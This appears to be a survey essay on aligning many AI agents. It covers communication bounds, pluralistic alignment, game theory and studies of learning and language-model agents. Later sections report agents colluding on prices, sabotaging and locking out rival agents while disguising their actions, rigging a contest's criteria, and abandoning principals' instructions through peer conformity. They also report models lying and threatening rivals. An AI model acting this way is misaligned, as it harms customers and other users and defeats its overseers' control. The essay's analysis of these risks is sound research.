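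The model has $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of the $D$ possible states of the world. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about how likely each state is and with private information that rules some states out.

Suppose the objective is customer satisfaction next month. Ana's agent expects a score of 0.7 and announces it. Ben's agent expected 0.4, but it knows what information could lead Ana's agent to announce 0.7, so it rules out every state in which her agent would have announced something else. It then announces its revised figure, and the exchange continues. The agents have reached agreement when the expectations of any two of them differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every objective, with a small permitted chance of failure, $\delta$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, all their expectations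 must be within 0.1 of one another on every objective with a probability of at least 95%.

Nayebi proved that rational agents with unlimited computing power can always get there, and that the number of messages they need is at most

$$O\!\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right),$$

where the $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The revised paper has the same bound.

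The first term counts the messages needed to build shared starting beliefs, which is up to about $N^2D$ for each objective. The second counts the messages needed to reach agreement from there. Nayebi used a procedure by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that brings each pair of agents into agreement within about $Ng^2/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages, where $g$ is the longest distance a message must travel through the network and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. If the agents form a ring, $g$ grows in proportion to $N$, so $Ng^2$ grows as $N^3$. To make all the pairs agree at once, Nayebi divided $\delta$ by $N^2$. Because $\delta$ is squared in the formula, this adds a factor of $N^4$, for a total of $N^7$. Dividing the chance of failure among the objectives in the same way turns $M$ into $M^3$.

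Going from 2 agents to 10 multiplies the first term by 25 and the second by $5^7$, or 78,125. An upper bound guarantees that one particular procedure will finish within that number of messages, but a better procedure may need far fewer, so the bound doesn't show that ten agents are tens of thousands of times harder to align than two. In a network where every agent can reach every other in a few steps, $g$ stays constant and the second term grows by a factor of only $5^5$, or 3,125.

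Only a lower bound can show that a cost is unavoidable. Nayebi proved that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any procedure must exchange at least on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. By this measure, going from 2 agents to 10 multiplies the unavoidable cost by only 25, and tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Nayebi describes his upper and lower bounds as matching up to polynomial terms, but in a large population these terms make an enormous difference. Going from 2 agents to 1,000 multiplies the lower bound by 250,000 and the second term of the upper bound by about 8 billion billion. The bounds also use different units, since one counts bits and the other counts messages, which can each contain many bits.

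The lower bound describes a worst case, and many real problems are easier. In the first version of his paper, Nayebi obtained the factor $N^2$ by adding up the communication needed between each pair of agents. If a central agent can instead collect everyone's estimates and send back one summary, the number of messages grows roughly in proportion to $N$.

For some narrower classes of procedure, Nayebi proved that the minimum amount of communication also grows with $D$ when the agents' starting beliefs differ. In one such class, the agents build shared beliefs by a particular method and no single message changes those beliefs much. This result is more worrying because thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to push $D$, the number of states, above a billion.

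Agents with limited computing power have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, and they can miss rare events. An event with a one-in-a-million chance takes about a million samples to find. Such an event hardly affects an average score, so missing it matters mainly if it would be a disaster. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating checks on the situations most important for safety. He also gives an example with two such agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, in which the upper bound on the number of steps they need exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, though they may need fewer.

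*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse values closely, train within a feasible amount of time and data, and stay robust to attacks and unfamiliar situations. As with Nayebi's bounds, the difficulty comes from a demanding standard, and the result doesn't apply if a developer accepts less on one of the three.

### Who has to agree, and about what?

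Nayebi's theorems apply less to conflicting principals than the word "alignment" suggests, because the agents in his model share the same scoring functions and differ only in their beliefs about the world. Nayebi treats ratings from human judges as one kind of message that agents could exchange, but judges can disagree because they want different things. Ana and Ben could agree about the price, taste and sales of organic beans and still want the agent to buy different ones. Communication can't settle this unless one of them changes their mind, so they still have to choose weights or find some other compromise.

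The model also requires every agent to agree with every other, which is why the work needed to reach agreement grows with $N^2$. A population may not need this. The coffee town has 203 agents, which form 20,503 pairs. If each agent only has to agree with its own principal, 203 pairs are enough, and the work grows in proportion to the number of agents. The lower bound therefore doesn't count against aligning many agents one at a time. But agents that each serve their own principal can still settle into a situation that is bad for everyone.

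### What changes when the agents keep learning?

The agents in the model learn only by ruling out possibilities. They remember every message, know how the others interpret what they hear, and pursue objectives that never change. They are also willing to agree, so they announce their true expectations. Real agents may break all of these assumptions. An agent that rewrites its notes can lose what it learned from a message last month, and the others may no longer know how to interpret what it announces. A seller's agent may gain by hiding what it expects.

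These differences weaken the guarantee that agreement is possible. Nayebi proved that willing agents with fixed objectives eventually agree, but the proof doesn't cover agents that mislead one another or whose objectives keep changing. The lower bound still holds, since Nayebi argues that anything difficult for ideal agents will be at least as difficult for real ones.

The problem can get worse when objectives change. Suppose a group of agents needs three weeks of messages to agree. If its objectives change every quarter, the group spends about three of every thirteen weeks catching up. If they change every week, any agreement is out of date by the time the agents reach it.

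But if one of ten objectives changes, the agents may only need to discuss that one, and a small change may take only a few messages. The lower bound applies to the hardest new problems, not to small amendments. Learning can also bring agents closer together if they learn from the same experience, which makes later agreement easier, or further apart if they specialise. Nayebi has no theorem about objectives that change, so his results don't prove that continual learning makes agreement impossible.

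### Would fewer objectives help?

Nayebi thinks alignment is still tractable in principle if people limit the number of objectives and use the structure of the task. Cutting 1,000 objectives to 5 reduces the lower bound by a factor of 200 and the second term of the upper bound by a factor of 8 million. Structure can help even more. If only 5 of the 30 yes-or-no facts affect the objective, the agents have to distinguish 32 states instead of about a billion. His guarantees for agents with limited computing power also require the agents to be able to score outcomes and sample one another's beliefs, and these guarantees hold for only some kinds of noise in the messages.

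This suggests agreeing on a few values that nearly everyone accepts and leaving the rest to individual principals. Nayebi's candidate is corrigibility, which means an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. He says a small set of values can capture it. Corrigibility is attractive because people who disagree about almost everything else may still want to be able to stop a dangerous machine.

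A short list doesn't remove the disagreement, though, because principals with different priorities will want different items on it. Arrow's theorem applies to that choice too, unless the principals' preferences are similar enough. Corrigibility also becomes ambiguous when an agent has several principals. If Ana tells the ordering agent to stop buying organic beans and Ben tells it to carry on, the agent can't accept both corrections. The owners can avoid this by agreeing that any one of them may stop the agent but only two together may restart it. Agreeing on that rule is much easier than agreeing on which beans to buy, but the rule also lets any one owner stop the coffee orders for everyone.

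### Aligned enough, for whom?

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that nobody should expect a single alignment target. LaCroix thinks that asking whether a system is aligned makes sense only if we also ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. For the bean-buying agent, we can answer the last two questions directly from the ratings in the table. Under the organic policy, the agent is fully aligned with Ben, partly with Ana and not at all with Cleo, and the cost of serving Ben is that Cleo gets her least favourite beans.

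LaCroix borrows the idea of a principal-agent problem from economics. The problem arises when someone (the principal) delegates work to another party (the agent) who may have different aims or know things the principal doesn't. He divides misalignment into three parts. A system's formal objective may be a poor measure of what its principal wants. The principal may be unable to see or check what the system is doing. And the system may serve some people at the expense of others. Fixing one part doesn't fix the others and can make them worse. For example, consulting more people makes the system more representative but makes its objective harder to write down.

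Predictive policing shows how the three can combine. The system is meant to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which are a better record of where police have been than of where crimes have happened. Heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests, so later versions of the system send even more police there. The residents are most affected but least able to correct the system. A developer who checked only whether it predicted arrests accurately might see no fault.

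LaCroix also argues that aligning AI with "the values of humanity" is impossible at any useful level of detail. As the number of people grows, the set of preferences they all share shrinks until it is practically empty or contains only abstractions such as fairness. This counts against a target that everyone already supports, but not against a compromise. A weighted sum doesn't require shared preferences, and organic beans had the highest total although only Ben liked them best. LaCroix separately objects that averaging smooths over legitimate differences between groups. He points to methods that preserve those differences, such as jury learning, which models the people who give feedback as separate evaluators. But if the system must take a single action, someone still has to choose the jury or decide how to combine its verdicts.

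He expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He calls this a scaling hypothesis, not a formal theorem. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits the pattern because it has a precise objective and few people have a direct stake in it. But a system can spread without much conflict if its users want similar things, so the number of people probably matters less than how much they disagree about decisions they have to share.

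LaCroix's most relevant claim for learning populations is that any solution that assumes a fixed objective, stable information or a uniform principal will eventually fail as the system drifts from the conditions the solution was designed for. He infers this from his framework and doesn't test it, and "eventually" could be a long time, since a fixed objective may last for years in a narrow job. Still, the experiments on learning agents give some support to the worry about drift, because agents became less safe while doing ordinary work that nobody had designed to harm them.

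A weakness of a relative standard is that a company may stop once it can say its agent is aligned enough for its customers, even if the agent harms everyone else. LaCroix's answer is that institutions should decide what counts as enough, and that affected communities should be able to contest the decision. This makes the standard a political choice, but so was the choice of weights in Harsanyi's sum.

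### Living with disagreement

Leibo and colleagues (2025) go further in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, replacing the search for shared values with the question of how people can live together. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which different communities keep different norms. They want people to share a sense of which behaviour is appropriate in which setting, and ways of settling conflicts before they escalate. When people consistently follow such norms, cooperation becomes more stable, and they can spend less effort on conflict and more on making progress.

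For the shop owners, this would mean giving up on finding the best beans. They could take turns instead, with the agent buying the cheapest beans one month, organic the next and local the month after. Each policy on its own gives one owner a rating of 0, but the rotation averages 5.3 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 4.3 for Cleo. None of them has to change their mind or accept the others' values. The rotation doesn't refute Arrow's theorem, because the owners still have to choose it over other options, but people who would never agree on a ranking may well agree to take turns.

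One objection is that this is relativism, since it seems to accept whatever norms a community has. Leibo and colleagues reply that good stitching holds a quilt together, whatever the patterns on its patches. They argue that norms can likewise vary while researchers study rigorously how communities learn, adapt and resolve conflicts. Their reply gives a way to judge whether an arrangement is stable, but it is less clear how to judge whether it is fair. Ana and Ben could always outvote Cleo and still keep the peace, as long as Cleo had no way to make trouble. Leibo and colleagues want communities to flourish as well as avoid conflict, but someone then has to say what flourishing means for the people who lose out.

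A patchwork may also take less work to maintain. In Nayebi's lower bound, the work needed to reach agreement grows with the square of the number of agents, so 1,000 agents need $1{,}000^2$, or 1,000,000, units of work. If the agents form 100 communities of 10, agreement within the communities takes 100 times $10^2$, or 10,000, units. Agreement among 100 representatives, one from each community, takes another 10,000. The total is 20,000, which is 50 times smaller, but this assumes that agents need to agree about most things only within their own community. That may be realistic for agents that work in separate hospitals or schools, but it is less realistic for the town's 203 coffee agents, because they all trade in the same market and a price change at one shop affects every one of them.

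## Can every agent serve its principal faithfully and the result still be bad?

In a shared market, each agent's best choice depends on what the other agents do. This can lead to a bad result even when there are only two agents and neither is faulty.

### A dilemma between loyal agents

Suppose Ana and Ben buy from the same roaster, and each has an agent that books delivery slots on the roaster's website. An agent can send one request and wait its turn, or flood the site with requests. If only one agent floods the site, it takes the best slots. If both do, the site slows so much that both shops get few deliveries. The table shows the owners' payoffs for each outcome, with Ana's first.

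| | Ben's agent waits | Ben's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent waits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's agent floods | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben's agent waits, Ana gets 5 when her agent floods and 3 when it waits. If Ben's agent floods, she gets 1 when her agent floods and 0 when it waits. Flooding is better for Ana in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. So two perfectly loyal agents will both flood the site, and each owner will get 1 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents flooding is its only *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

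Neither agent has misunderstood its owner, disobeyed or drifted, so a developer who examined either one would find nothing to correct. More loyalty wouldn't help, because an agent that waited would serve its owner worse. If one company owned both shops, it would have both agents wait, because their combined payoff would then be 6 rather than 5 or 2. So the one-principal approach can handle this case as long as the agents share a principal.

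A developer could try to make each agent count the other owner's payoff at a fraction $w$ of its own owner's. When the other agent waits, waiting is then worth $3 + 3w$ and flooding is worth 5, so the agent waits if $w$ is at least 2/3. (When the other agent floods, 1/4 is enough.) But Ana's agent would then care two-thirds as much about Ben's business as about hers, and if Ben kept his agent, she could raise her payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to one that ignores Ben's. An enforceable agreement to wait would avoid this. Loyal agents would sign it because each owner would get 3 instead of 1, but someone would have to enforce it.

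### When the customers pay

The same payoffs can apply to prices. Suppose two agents run competing shops for their owners, and each can keep coffee at five dollars a bag or cut it to four. Each owner gets 3 if both agents keep the high price and 1 if both cut it. An agent that cuts alone takes the other shop's customers. Loyal agents both cut their prices, which is bad for the owners but good for anyone who buys coffee.

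In this case, escaping the dilemma harms customers. Agents that cared about each other's owners, or that could sign an agreement, would hold the price at five dollars, and the owners' extra profit would come from the customers. No pricing agent has a customer as its principal. The customers' agents can look for a better offer, but they won't find one if every shop charges the same. An owner who checks its agent's performance will be more satisfied with the agent when it colludes.

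### When the other agents learn too

So far, the agents have known the payoffs and chosen once. A learning agent has a harder problem, because its environment contains other agents that are also changing. Ana's agent may spend weeks learning that $4.50 sells well while Ben's agent is learning to undercut that price.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether such learners can be relied on to reach an equilibrium. A learning process is *uncoupled* if the way each player adjusts can depend on its own payoffs and the other players' actions, but not on the other players' payoffs. Pricing agents normally fit this description, because Ana's agent can see Ben's prices but not his costs or profits. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled process is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one. Earlier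 results of this kind had assumed that players adjust in ways that tend to raise their payoffs, but Hart and Mas-Colell showed that the lack of information about other players' payoffs is enough to rule out a guarantee.

One of their examples has three players in a ring. Each player chooses between two actions and wants to differ from the next player. At the only equilibrium, everyone picks each action half the time. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ picks the first action, and let $f_i$ be the speed at which that probability changes. A small change in player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to a point where player 1 picks the first action 51% of the time and the others still pick it 50% of the time. If the process always leads to equilibrium, player 1 must stay put there. But player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so it would also stay put at 51% in the original game, where it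 should go back to 50%. Nothing pulls player 1 back, and the same is true of the other two:

$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\partial f_3}{\partial x_3} = 0.$$

Small disturbances die out only if every eigenvalue of the matrix of all such derivatives has a negative real part. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of these three terms, which is zero, so their real parts can't all be negative.

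The theorem rules out a guarantee for all games but allows convergence in many of them. Uncoupled learners can reliably reach equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in games that players can solve by ruling out inferior actions. The prisoner's dilemma is of the second kind, so learning may lead both agents to the payoff of 1. The theorem also assumes that players adjust smoothly and respond only to the current state. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* later showed that players who experiment at random and have some memory can find an equilibrium. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, remembering the last two rounds is enough. But these methods work by searching, which could take very long in a large population.

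Uncoupled learners can always reach a weaker kind of stability, called *correlated equilibrium*. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow door, and a light tells one to go and the other to wait. Each does best by obeying as long as the other obeys. In general, let $p$ be the probability that a signal recommends action $a_i$ to player $i$ and actions $a_{-i}$ to everyone else. The signal produces a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every alternative action $a_i'$,

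$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\left[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right] \geq 0,$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff. In other words, nobody gains on average by disobeying a recommendation.

Learners can approach correlated equilibrium without a light or any other signal. Each one tracks its regret, which is how much more it would have earned if it had replaced one action with another every time it took it. It then shifts towards the actions it regrets not taking. If every player's regrets go to zero, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell cite several procedures that achieve this, including one they published in 2000. They suggest, not entirely seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

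This result concerns averages, so the agents may keep changing what they do from week to week. It also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, no agent would obey a recommendation to wait, because flooding always leaves its owner better off, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to flood. The agents can have no regret and still leave both owners with 1.

### Why repetition allows both cooperation and collusion

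Repetition gives the agents a way out, because each can make its future behaviour depend on what the other has done. Suppose both wait until one of them floods, after which both flood forever. This plan is called a grim trigger. If each agent values next week's payoff at a fraction $\delta$ of this week's, waiting forever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Flooding now is worth 5 this week and 1 in every later week. Waiting is at least as good if

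$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta \geq \frac{1}{2}.$$

An agent that cares at least half as much about next week as about this week will therefore cooperate. The general result is known as the folk theorem. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why sellers don't need a secret agreement to keep prices high, but must be patient and able to see when a rival has cut its price.

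The calculation is the same whether the agents are sharing a website or keeping coffee prices high. An agent that has learned to return favours and punish cheating can use the same skills to take part in a cartel. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because flooding the website every week is still an equilibrium. Whether the agents reach that outcome or a better one depends on what they learn.

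### Pricing agents that learned to collude

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with agents that learned by trial and error. Their agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with a value for every action $a$ in every situation $s$. After each period, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

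Here $\pi$ is the profit the agent has just made, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random. Under certain conditions, a single Q-learner is guaranteed to find the best strategy in an environment with fixed rules, but this guarantee no longer holds when its rivals are learning too.

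In the main experiment, two sellers with the same algorithm chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is their average profit, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the one-period Nash equilibrium, and $\pi^M$ is the profit if they acted as a monopoly. Competition gives 0 and perfect collusion gives 1. Depending on the settings, the two sellers captured 70% to 90% of the gain. In one setting that the researchers examined closely, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Nearly all the sessions settled down, even though no theorem guaranteed it. In that setting, about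 half of them ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game and most of the rest came close.

High prices don't prove collusion, because the agents might not have learned that cutting prices would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both then returned to the old price, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Agents that couldn't remember past prices, or that gave little weight to future profits, charged close to the competitive price. This is strong evidence that threats were keeping prices high, since a threat works only if the agent being threatened gives weight to future profits and its rival can remember the price cut. None of the agents learned the grim trigger,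 perhaps because their random experiments would soon have set it off.

The main weakness is that the agents learned slowly. At a middle setting, they took about 850,000 periods to settle. If prices changed once an hour, that would be 97 years, although prices began to rise much earlier. Also, all the sellers in these experiments used the same learning method, and they had almost stopped experimenting by the time the researchers measured the results.

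### What has happened since

Researchers still disagree about how often learned high prices are true collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) reviews studies that attribute some of these prices to agents exploring too little, and another study that found that the algorithm's design can determine whether prices end up competitive. Lee also describes a study of real markets by Assad and colleagues, who looked at German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is consistent with the algorithms responding to each other, though it doesn't show how they do so.

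Language models have made slow learning less of an obstacle to collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that earlier algorithms often needed long training and that competitors might exploit them. Lee describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few dozen periods. They were told only to maximise long-run profit. Their weights didn't change, so they learned through memory, carrying information forward in a price history and short notes to themselves.

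Keppo and colleagues tested how easily such collusion breaks down, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10% when one seller gave no weight to future profits, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learner that was still learning charged 8% more than the competitive price. Among identical patient sellers, the premium was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

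Lee's experiment had four sellers in every market and used small, cheap models from four developers. Some markets had four copies of one model, and others had a mixture. Each type of market ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The agents kept a record of the last 20 periods, plus a plan and a lesson in their own words. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the last column of the table, 1 means customers did as well as under competition, and 0 means they did as badly as under a monopoly.

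| Sellers | Share of the gain from collusion | Average price | Customer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 0.94 |

Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion, and the differences for individual pairs of models weren't statistically significant once Lee corrected for the number of tests. The market with one of each model was less collusive than the average market of copies of a single model, and the evidence for this difference was stronger.

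The GPT markets were bad for almost everyone. Prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, and the sellers made less than they would have by competing. Something similar happened in 4 of the 20 Gemini markets, where prices froze at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. These groups failed because their agents were incompetent at serving their owners, whereas the dilemma shows that a group can fail even when every agent is competent.

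The agents that did most to raise prices also didn't profit most from collusion. In markets that mixed Gemini with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers settled at an average price of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers at 1.79. The slightly cheaper DeepSeek sellers made more money, and the Gemini sellers rarely cut their prices in response. A regulator looking for the agent that pushed prices up would therefore find one whose owner had gained relatively little.

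Telling agents not to collude may help in some cases. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But in a quantity-setting game that Lee describes, outside enforcement reduced collusion and a prohibition in the prompt did not.

### Anthropic's pricing game and job queue

Anthropic tested larger groups of agents in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In its pricing games, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent told the others that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

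Anthropic also reports collusion when the agents couldn't talk, because they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. This evidence is weaker than that from the games with a private channel, where the agents put their agreement in writing. Sellers with the same product and costs may also charge the same price when they compete, and Anthropic reports neither the price level nor any test of whether the agents punished price cuts.

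The job queue is closer to Ana and Ben's booking problem. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs would have gone through if the agents had held back, so the size of the loss is unclear. But the pattern matches the dilemma, because an agent that checked less often would probably have lost its place to the others.

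Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on good practice might prevent such failures, depending on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. The forum would help with queues, but the pricing agents used their private channel to fix prices, so whoever runs the forum would have to let agents agree to take turns on a server while stopping them from agreeing on coffee prices. Communication also doesn't always produce cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

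### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In its most detailed experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model instructions that they couldn't all carry out. Each had to translate the same piece of server software from Python into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents worked for up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested. Anthropic says it had seen similar behaviour in real use.

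Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, shut one another out of the system and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Many episodes ended when one agent locked the others out. Some episodes ended because all but one of the agents gave up or because they all agreed to a truce, and some never ended.

Each agent was trying to carry out its instructions, not pursue a goal of its own. A researcher who had tested it alone on the same task would probably have found it a competent programmer. But unlike the agents in the dilemma, these agents can't be called fully faithful, because few people who ask for a software translation want their agent to sabotage a colleague's, even if they never said so. Better judgement in each agent might have prevented some of the harm.

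The results partly support this. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all, but 98% of those with Mythos 5, a later model, ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in. If newer models usually settle such conflicts, ordinary progress in training single agents may be enough.

Anthropic disagrees, arguing that capability and cooperativeness are separate qualities because its Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace later. A more capable agent can also use force sooner. The outcomes show that capability doesn't prevent force, but not that the two qualities are separate. All the models came from one developer, and the one that reached a truce in 98% of episodes is also among the most capable. Still, on a system that customers were using, an hour of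 sabotage would mean an hour of disruption even if the agents later reached a truce and apologised.

The agents in each episode were also copies of one model and so likely to find the same compromises reasonable, which may have made a truce easier to reach than it would be between agents from rival developers. Anthropic doesn't report that the agents carried anything from one episode to the next, so the experiment didn't test lasting change in them. The three instructions conflicted, but no real principals were waiting for the results. Agents that all work for one company can sensibly ask a human to step in, but agents working for rival shop owners have no common manager to ask.

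In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The other two gave up their original instructions. This was better than continued sabotage, but it made them less faithful to their principals. Two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted the contest.

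The same willingness to compromise could be harmful in a market. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that developers have to balance three aims: agents should coordinate well, avoid needless conflict and not collude. He cites Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between agents that run businesses, in which Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training for business tasks and partly to training meant to help its models resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Training one model can therefore change how a whole market of its copies behaves. But some of that training was there to protect the model's users from other agents, so removing it may make the market fairer but the agents easier to exploit.

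## Can agents that learn from one another lose their alignment?

The loyal agents that flooded the roaster's website were responding to payoffs, and different payoffs would have changed what they did. Agents can also affect one another without any change in payoffs, because they may treat what their peers say and do as a guide to how they should behave. Suppose Ana tells her agent to ask her before it switches suppliers. The agent then reads a forum where forty other agents say they no longer ask their owners about such things, and it stops asking too, though nobody has offered it a reward and Ana hasn't changed her instruction.

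An experimenter could tell the two mechanisms apart by hiding the forum. If a reward led the agent to stop asking, hiding the forum would make no difference. If the agent was copying its peers, it should start asking again, unless it had already saved the new habit in its notes. Developers can't simply train agents to ignore their peers, though, because an agent that knows little about a task often does better by copying agents that know more.

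### One agent's leaning against the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly language models follow a majority. Each main simulation had 50 agents running on the same model, and each agent supported one of two opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At every step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it what the other 49 supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, their weights never changed, and nobody rewarded them for agreeing.

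Call the opinions A and B, and let $m$ be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. An even split gives $m = 0$, and $m = -1$ means that everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A follows

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\},$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. The number $h$ is the agent's own leaning, which is positive if it favours A. The number $\beta$ measures how sharply the agent responds to the majority and its leaning together. An agent with $h = 0.1$ favours A until more than 55% of the group supports B, because $m + h$ then becomes negative.

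If every agent follows this rule, the expected difference between the two shares is $P - (1-P)$, which equals $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. The group therefore settles where

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)].$$

When $\beta$ is 1 or less, this equation has only one solution, on the side the agents lean towards. When $\beta$ is above 1 and the leaning is weak, the group can also settle on the other side. That second resting place disappears when the curve on the right only just touches the straight line on the left, so that both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve there is $\beta(1-m^2)$, which gives $|m| = \sqrt{1-1/\beta}$. Putting this back into the equation gives the strongest leaning that a majority can hold down:

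$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 2$, the limit is about 0.27. Suppose one group has a leaning of 0.1 and another has a leaning of 0.4, and each starts with 95% of its agents supporting B, so that $m = -0.9$. If all the agents update at once, which keeps the arithmetic simple, $m$ changes as follows.

| Round | Leaning of 0.1 | Leaning of 0.4 |
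|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −0.93 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.93 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.93 | 0.64 |
| 6 | −0.93 | 0.97 |

Agents with a leaning of 0.1 would choose A 60% of the time in an evenly divided group. Here about 97% of them keep supporting B, because each one sees that nearly everyone else does. Agents with a leaning of 0.4 start from the same position but return to A within six rounds. The group with a leaning of 0.1 also returns to A if fewer than about 60% of its agents support B at the start. Above that tipping point, it moves towards B.

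### What nine models did

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, and the equation fitted nearly all the combinations. They then counted the pairs that fell inside the limit, where a group can get stuck on the side it disfavours. The share was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B had fewer vulnerable pairs because they followed the majority less closely. To check the predictions, the researchers took 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. As predicted, groups stayed there on the pairs inside the limit and recovered on the rest.

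How vulnerable the groups were depended on the model and the question. Given a choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups of Gemma 3 27B agents settled on the first if they started evenly divided. When 70% of the agents started with the second, some groups settled on it, and at 90% nearly all did. Groups of Llama agents settled on the first option whatever the starting split. On energy, the Gemma groups always ended up supporting renewables.

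As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased, while the agents' own leanings tended to weaken. Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was large in only one of three families. Rewording the prompt did not change the shape of the curve, but it moved some pairs across the limit.

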